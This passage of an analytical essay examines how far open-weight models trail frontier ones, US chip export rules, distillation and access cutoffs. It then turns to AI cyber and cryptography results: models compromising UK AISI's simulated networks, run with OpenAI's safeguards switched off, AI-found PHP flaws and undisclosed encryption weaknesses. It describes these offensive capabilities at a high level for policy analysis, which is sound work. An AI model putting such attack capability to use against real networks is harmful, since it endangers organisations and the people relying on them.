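Frontier models also differ from machine tools in that most users rent them from an American company, while factory owners abroad could buy a machine tool and keep it. An inventor who can cut off foreign users has some control over where the technology spreads.

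### How long leads last

The best evidence on copying comes from open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them and the strongest are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on an index of many tests, finds the first public closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the days between the two models.

On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, so by this measure Chinese open models are about three months ahead of American ones.

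Other groups find longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists gaps of three to seven months, depending on the date and the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's figure for cybersecurity. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also measured the lag in its evaluation of a DeepSeek model (CAISI, 2026), as did the UK's AI Security Institute in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

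| Measured by | Open models | Skill | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Average of the best since January | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open models as a group | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
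| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | December 2026 | About 3 months |

Some of the spread comes from when the lag is measured, because a lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Moonshot had been selling access to it since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), when it was 52 days behind. The 52-day figure is the fairer one for Chinese models, as opposed to open models.

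The measured lag also depends on the starting date. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) counts about five months from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview to the arrival of comparable models. Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use only in June, two months after the announcement, so counting from June would give a lag of about three months.

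The three-month and six-to-seven-month figures also describe different models with different skills. Epoch AI's cybersecurity figure is for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Moonshot chose to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), so a low cybersecurity score for Kimi could partly reflect that decision. Kimi K3, the model before it, was already well below the best models in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

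Open models are not always further behind on cybersecurity than on other skills. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was comparable to an American model from December 2025 in overall ability, but to a later one, from February 2026, in cybersecurity.

Public tests tend to understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions or similar ones, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how the models perform on unfamiliar work.

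#### Has the lag grown as AI progress sped up?

If American companies now use AI to speed up their own research, as METR found at Anthropic, their rivals should be falling further behind. Suppose a Chinese developer is three months behind an American one and both progress at the same pace, until the American developer doubles its pace. A year later, the Chinese developer has reached the point that the American one passed seven and a half months earlier, so the lag has more than doubled.

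On general measures, Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and Raschka put it at about three for December. On cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. Chinese developers therefore seem to have sped up too, which is evidence against a runaway lead so far.

The evidence from these comparisons isn't conclusive, because they use different tests and cover only publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A government with access to those models might have a longer lead than any public index can measure.

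The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same, because a three-month lead represents twice as much progress when the leader is moving twice as fast. The four-month lag Epoch AI found in May corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A programmer would notice that improvement, but it is hardly enough for a state to dominate the world.

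### Chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls are meant to limit Chinese companies' computing power, which they need to train models, test ideas and serve users. But a Chinese company could rent chips in a data centre abroad instead of importing them. The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is intended to prevent this (Tang, 2026, *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*).

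Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main changes:

- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.
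- Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk that someone will divert them. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt.
- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports.
- The government has withdrawn most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled some model weights.

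"Significant" computing power means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rates about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Developers train frontier models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so the limit would block a Chinese company from training such a model in a foreign data centre without a licence. The rule also counts linked data centres together, so a provider can't stay under the limit by splitting the chips between buildings.

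In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, says the rule will help protect America's lead. The rule is too new for anyone to know whether it will. Chinese companies stayed within months of the frontier despite earlier controls, but they might have been even closer without those controls.

Chip controls may affect how much AI a country can use more than they affect the quality of its best model. If two countries have equally good models but one has five times as many chips, that country can run about five times as many agents, an advantage that test scores don't measure. The number of chips matters to Hendrycks and colleagues' argument because they expect power to depend on both chips and the quality of AI. It also matters to Ding's argument because a country can't spread AI through its economy without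 enough computing power to run it.

### Distillation

A company short of chips can save some of the work by learning from a competitor's model. In distillation, developers send a strong model many questions, collect its answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. The answers are cheap, even though the strong model's developers may have spent a great deal learning how to produce them. Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $20 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word), so a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $40,000.

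Distillation can shorten a company's lag, but copying alone is unlikely to put it in front. The company has to wait until it can use the stronger model, and even then it doesn't get that model's weights. It also still needs a good base model and chips of its own.

American developers have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

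Outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation contributed to Chinese models. American companies have reason to stress it because it makes their rivals' progress look borrowed, and Chinese companies have reason to play it down because they want credit for their own engineering.

If distillation is the main reason Chinese models stay close to American ones, they should fall noticeably further behind when American companies withhold a model or detect and block the accounts that copy it.

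A company that needs customers can't easily block all copying of its model, because competitors would copy the answers it sells. Keeping the model private protects the company's lead but gives up the revenue that pays for the next model. Revenue may matter at least as much to companies that are behind. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, since developers who give their weights away still have to pay for training.

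### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no company that can build a frontier model, so they need a secure way to access one. Renting from an American company is the easiest way, but it failed in June, when the US order on foreign access led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access. The order covered even Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), and the company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after two and a half weeks.

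The interruption was short, and customers could use other models in the meantime. But it showed foreign governments that the US government can cut off access to a model overnight. A bank or hospital that had built its work around several American models would be in serious trouble if an order covered all of them.

Building data centres at home gives a state only partial protection. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes between having data centres on a state's own territory, owning the cloud companies that run them, and controlling the supply of chips. Under the November rule, an exporter can send advanced chips to an American company's data centre in Malaysia without a licence if the company qualifies, but needs a licence to send them to a Malaysian company's data centre. Malaysia would host the American data centre, gain jobs and supply the electricity,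 but the American company would control the computing power.

Open-weight models offer more independence, because nobody can remotely switch off a copy that a government has downloaded. Most countries could also acquire the hardware needed to run one. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a single copy takes up 1.1 terabytes of memory and needs at least 14 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Serving a whole country would take many more, but far fewer than training a frontier model.

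The short lag of open models is therefore good news for these countries. A tax office that reads documents with a model three to six months behind the best loses very little. The lag matters more to a country defending its networks against attackers with newer models. These countries also depend on Moonshot, Amazon and others continuing to release their weights, since an old copy will keep working but won't improve.

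If Ding is right, such countries could gain a lot by training people to use AI well, without building a frontier model. A few also have bargaining power because they supply things frontier developers need. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Most countries have no such leverage and would have to buy from several suppliers or share computing power with their neighbours.

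### What leaders believe

Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that President Trump told other leaders at the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". The remark is good evidence of how Trump talks about AI, and probably of what he believes. But a politician could say this whether or not it were true, so it is no evidence that a lead in AI produces lasting power.

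Trump may have used "super intelligence" differently from Hendrycks and colleagues. In the same speech, he argued for the term as a new name for frontier AI, which would include the models people already use.

Leaders have misjudged such races before. In the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States had more. By then, the belief in a Soviet lead had helped to justify building hundreds more American missiles.

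The belief that a lead in AI gives a state lasting power can be dangerous even if it is wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials who consider losing the AI race unacceptable might tolerate a greater than 10% chance of losing control of their own AI.

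## What AI's hacking and cryptography results have changed for governments

Frontier models have changed government action more directly in cybersecurity than in any other field. In 2026, officials warned company boards to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, sped up plans to replace much of the world's encryption, and asked AI companies to pause some of their research. Outsiders can examine part of the evidence behind these decisions, but the companies and the US government have kept the most important findings secret.

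### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, it had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and worked out how to exploit them. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their own software first. This programme, Project Glasswing, cost more than $100 million.

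A flaw is a mistake in a program that someone might be able to misuse, and an exploit is a working way to misuse it. Many flaws never lead to an exploit because other protections prevent it. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence on Mythos’ ability to find flaws and write exploits. It concluded that the jump in writing exploits was real and large, about seven months ahead of the previous trend.

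How much AI helped find flaws in practice was unclear. Reports of new flaws surged during Project Glasswing, but spending on the search surged too. If a company spends five times as much looking for flaws and finds three times as many, the result doesn't show that its new tool is better than the old one.

Governments reacted before this review came out. Officials in several countries met banks to assess the risk, and by early May the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Security specialists were calmer. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but said that what people knew about its use in the field didn't justify the response.

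Official warnings still grew stronger. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told leaders that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August more than 100 companies issued a similar warning about hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. Several of these companies sell AI models or security products, so they had both inside knowledge and a commercial interest.

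### Britain's simulated company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models can carry out a whole attack. It builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model gets without human help. The first network that any model beat requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten.

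OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of AISI's test networks, which suggested to the institute that the gains were not limited to one family of models (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). By restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore gave defenders some time but couldn't keep the hacking ability inside one company.

These early networks had weak defences, and Quinn reported that AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. AISI came closer to an answer on 1 December with *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. AISI's engineers had hardened the Zero Energy network and had not deliberately planted any way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost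 was $168.

Going from three successes in ten to a success every time doesn't have to take a large improvement in skill. If a 32-step attack needs every step to work and the steps are independent, a 30% chance of finishing means each step succeeds about 96% of the time. At 99% per step, the chance of finishing would be 72%. The December network was different and harder, though, so the models must have improved by more than this.

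AISI ran the test under conditions that favoured the attacker:

- OpenAI's safeguards, which are meant to stop customers from using the models this way, were off.
- Nobody was defending the network. In a real company, staff might notice strange activity and disconnect the affected machines.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network once they have a foothold and nobody is watching, but weaker evidence that they could break into a bank from outside. Even if most real attacks would fail, the low cost matters because someone with unrestricted access to such a model could make 1,000 attempts for $168,000. If defenders stopped 99 in every 100, ten would still succeed.

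Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar improvement in a test the security firm ran with OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still failed more than 60% of them. OpenAI had said in September that Astra reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it would at first limit the strongest abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). AISI believes its own results support the rating.

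### The PHP flaws

The closest thing to a real-world test of the warnings came on 21 October, when the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws during audits that used OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, October 2026, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*).

Maintainers normally prepare a fix in private and announce the flaw only when the fix is ready, but this time word leaked early. Attackers can often work out a flaw from a hint or from the fix itself, and many people feared that AI would let them do so before millions of websites had updated. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget recounted in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026).

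The disaster didn't follow, at least in the first few days. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

The alarm may have been excessive, or it may have prevented damage by prompting people to install the fixes quickly. Attackers who wanted to spy rather than cause damage would also have tried to avoid notice. Still, if AI had already made attackers much faster than defenders, a publicised flaw in most of the world's websites should have led to obvious damage. AI also helped defenders, who used it to find the flaws first.

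Replacing a weak encryption method takes much longer than installing a software fix, which a website owner can do in minutes, so governments have responded to AI's cryptography results with longer-term plans.

### How better mathematics threatens encryption

Much of the internet's encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but finding the primes from their product could take longer than anyone can wait. A browser and a bank can use a problem like this to agree on a secret key without any previous contact.

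Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems encryption relies on are hard. People trust them because experts have tried for decades to solve them and failed. A model that is good at finding new mathematics can therefore threaten encryption without breaking into any computers.

Governments were already planning to replace the older methods because a large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could solve the math problems they rely on. NIST, the US standards agency, has adopted new "post-quantum" methods based on different mathematics. The two main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to some other point is very hard in so many dimensions.

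In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described the first substantial results. Mythos Preview had helped researchers weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and improve attacks on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better, because the world was already choosing new methods and a weakness is easier to deal with if it is found before everyone has installed them.

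### Two separate sets of findings

Two announcements within a week led many people to think that AI had broken the internet's encryption. They were about different discoveries.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with computer-checked proofs. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The fourth gives a faster way to solve certain lattice problems, but it needs a quantum computer that doesn't yet exist. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

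Anthropic had shown the work to a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, before publishing it. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), the group found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The group expected the attack to improve but still advised everyone to keep moving to the post-quantum methods.

The other discoveries concern encryption that people use now. On 2 December three US cybersecurity bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The NSA and its partners did not consider this "an immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They named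 no algorithms, withheld their methods and said the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers.

| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they concern | Mathematics related to the newer, post-quantum methods | Some of the methods now in use |
| Published | Yes, with computer-checked proofs | No |
| Who else has assessed them | A panel of cryptographers | The US government and Britain's cybersecurity agency |
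| Immediate danger | None to systems in use | No immediate, widespread threat, according to the US agencies |

A cryptographic method can be weaker than experts believed and still be safe for now. Suppose the best known attack on a cipher needs 2^128 steps, and someone finds one that needs only 2^100. The new attack is about 270 million times faster, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish it. Cryptographers would start replacing the cipher anyway, because attacks tend to improve.

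Outsiders have tried to infer which methods are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, argued that a common type of elliptic-curve encryption is probably broken or much weaker than people thought, because the NSA favours the alternatives in its advice. This inference is reasonable but uncertain. As Matishak and Martin point out, the methods the NSA told operators to remove lack approval for the most sensitive US networks anyway, and the guidance doesn't describe them as broken or weakened.

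Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported on 3 December, before the companies' statement, that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The statement doesn't contradict this. Nobody outside a small group can tell how serious the weaknesses are. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which makes an error or exaggeration less likely, but also makes it more likely that a third company, perhaps in another country, could find the same ones.

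### A faster replacement of the world's encryption

The US government set its timetable before the warnings. An executive order in June gave agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until 2031 to change their digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish everything. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), the NSA announced further measures under the order in September, and its own rules for the most sensitive networks set a deadline of 1 January 2027.

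On 2 December the NSA told the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" the change. It asked them to list everywhere they use encryption, buy only equipment that supports the new methods, and make sure they can replace an algorithm again later. Some devices have the old methods built into their hardware, so their owners will have to replace them.

The agency also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. If a hospital must keep its records private for 20 years and switches to the new encryption in 2030, records it sent by the old method just before the switch must stay secret until almost 2050. The new encryption can't protect copies already stored, so delay does harm even if nobody can use the weaknesses for years.

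NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's published results, remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and wanted organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to them. But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST, the agency responsible for civilian encryption, gave no technical details, and that most experts who know more have had to promise secrecy. The public had to learn about its own encryption mainly from the NSA, an intelligence agency that many cryptographers distrust.

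Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the Americans, confirmed that the undisclosed discovery was new and valid (The Record, December 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*). The Register, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reported that British officials also saw "no immediate threat". The confirmation is useful support from a second government, but it isn't fully independent because Britain is a close ally and relied on an American briefing.

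Anthropic and OpenAI have also brought forward their plans to finish replacing the encryption in their own systems, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly backed the government's call. When a company that knows of a secret weakness spends money to replace its own encryption years early, that is better evidence of what it believes than a press release.

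### Who may do the research

The government has also begun to influence which research AI companies do. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and to demand to see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

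Governments often require clearances for secret projects they fund, but rarely for theoretical research in private companies. In the 1990s the US government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption, and eventually failed. The new proposals would be its strictest attempt since then.

A good argument for some government control is that a method for breaking encryption in use could harm almost everyone, and publishing it before people can switch to other encryption would help attackers most. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees the results.

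Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies can do the same research, and "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The pause has already set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one of Reuters' sources. If Chinese developers are about 90 days behind, as some estimates suggest, they could have closed roughly two-thirds of that gap during the pause. That assumes the lag in public models also applies to private cryptography research, which no outsider has measured.

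Clearances would also create a practical problem. American AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and the government could classify some cryptographers' own work and bar them from seeing it. The companies would then have fewer people looking for weaknesses in the post-quantum methods that organizations are rushing to install. Anthropic and OpenAI hinted at this disagreement in their statement, which cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

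### The White House Accord

The broadest US response is much looser. On 29 September, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", the name Trump prefers, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The NSA and NIST therefore write "SI" in their warnings, even when they mean models anyone can buy.

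In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The commitments are voluntary, so a company that missed a deadline would not be breaking the law. They could still be useful if, for instance, an outside auditor discovered that too many employees can reach a model with its safeguards off. But the first deadline comes a month before the minimum standards are due, so the companies have to hire auditors before anyone has settled exactly what the auditors should check.

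The government can be much more forceful, as it was in June with its order on foreign access to two Anthropic models. This gives companies a reason to cooperate with voluntary rules, even though the Accord contains no penalties.

### An advantage in one field

If a government learned of a weakness in common encryption before its rivals did, it could read messages they believed were private. The NSA is in an unusual position because it breaks foreign codes, which is easier when a weakness stays secret, but also protects American ones, which is easier when people are warned. By urging a public switch, the agency has given up some of its possible advantage, presumably because the United States also has much to lose. But the details are still secret, and a right to see new findings first would help the code-breakers as well as the defenders.

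Any such advantage would shrink as other countries changed their encryption or found the weaknesses themselves. New encryption wouldn't remove the advantage completely, because messages already collected would remain exposed.

Reading an enemy's messages can be extremely valuable without deciding a conflict. In the Second World War, British and American code-breakers read many German naval messages and helped convoys avoid submarines, but the Allies still needed ships, aircraft and armies to win. Similarly, a state that can break into networks cheaply may be able to steal plans or disrupt a power grid, but that doesn't give it more factories or a more productive workforce.

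These results are strong evidence that frontier models matter to national security, and the behaviour of the NSA and the companies suggests that they think so too. The results don't show a general shift of power between states. Unlike running a ministry or equipping an army, hacking and cryptography are among the easily checked tasks that suit current models best.
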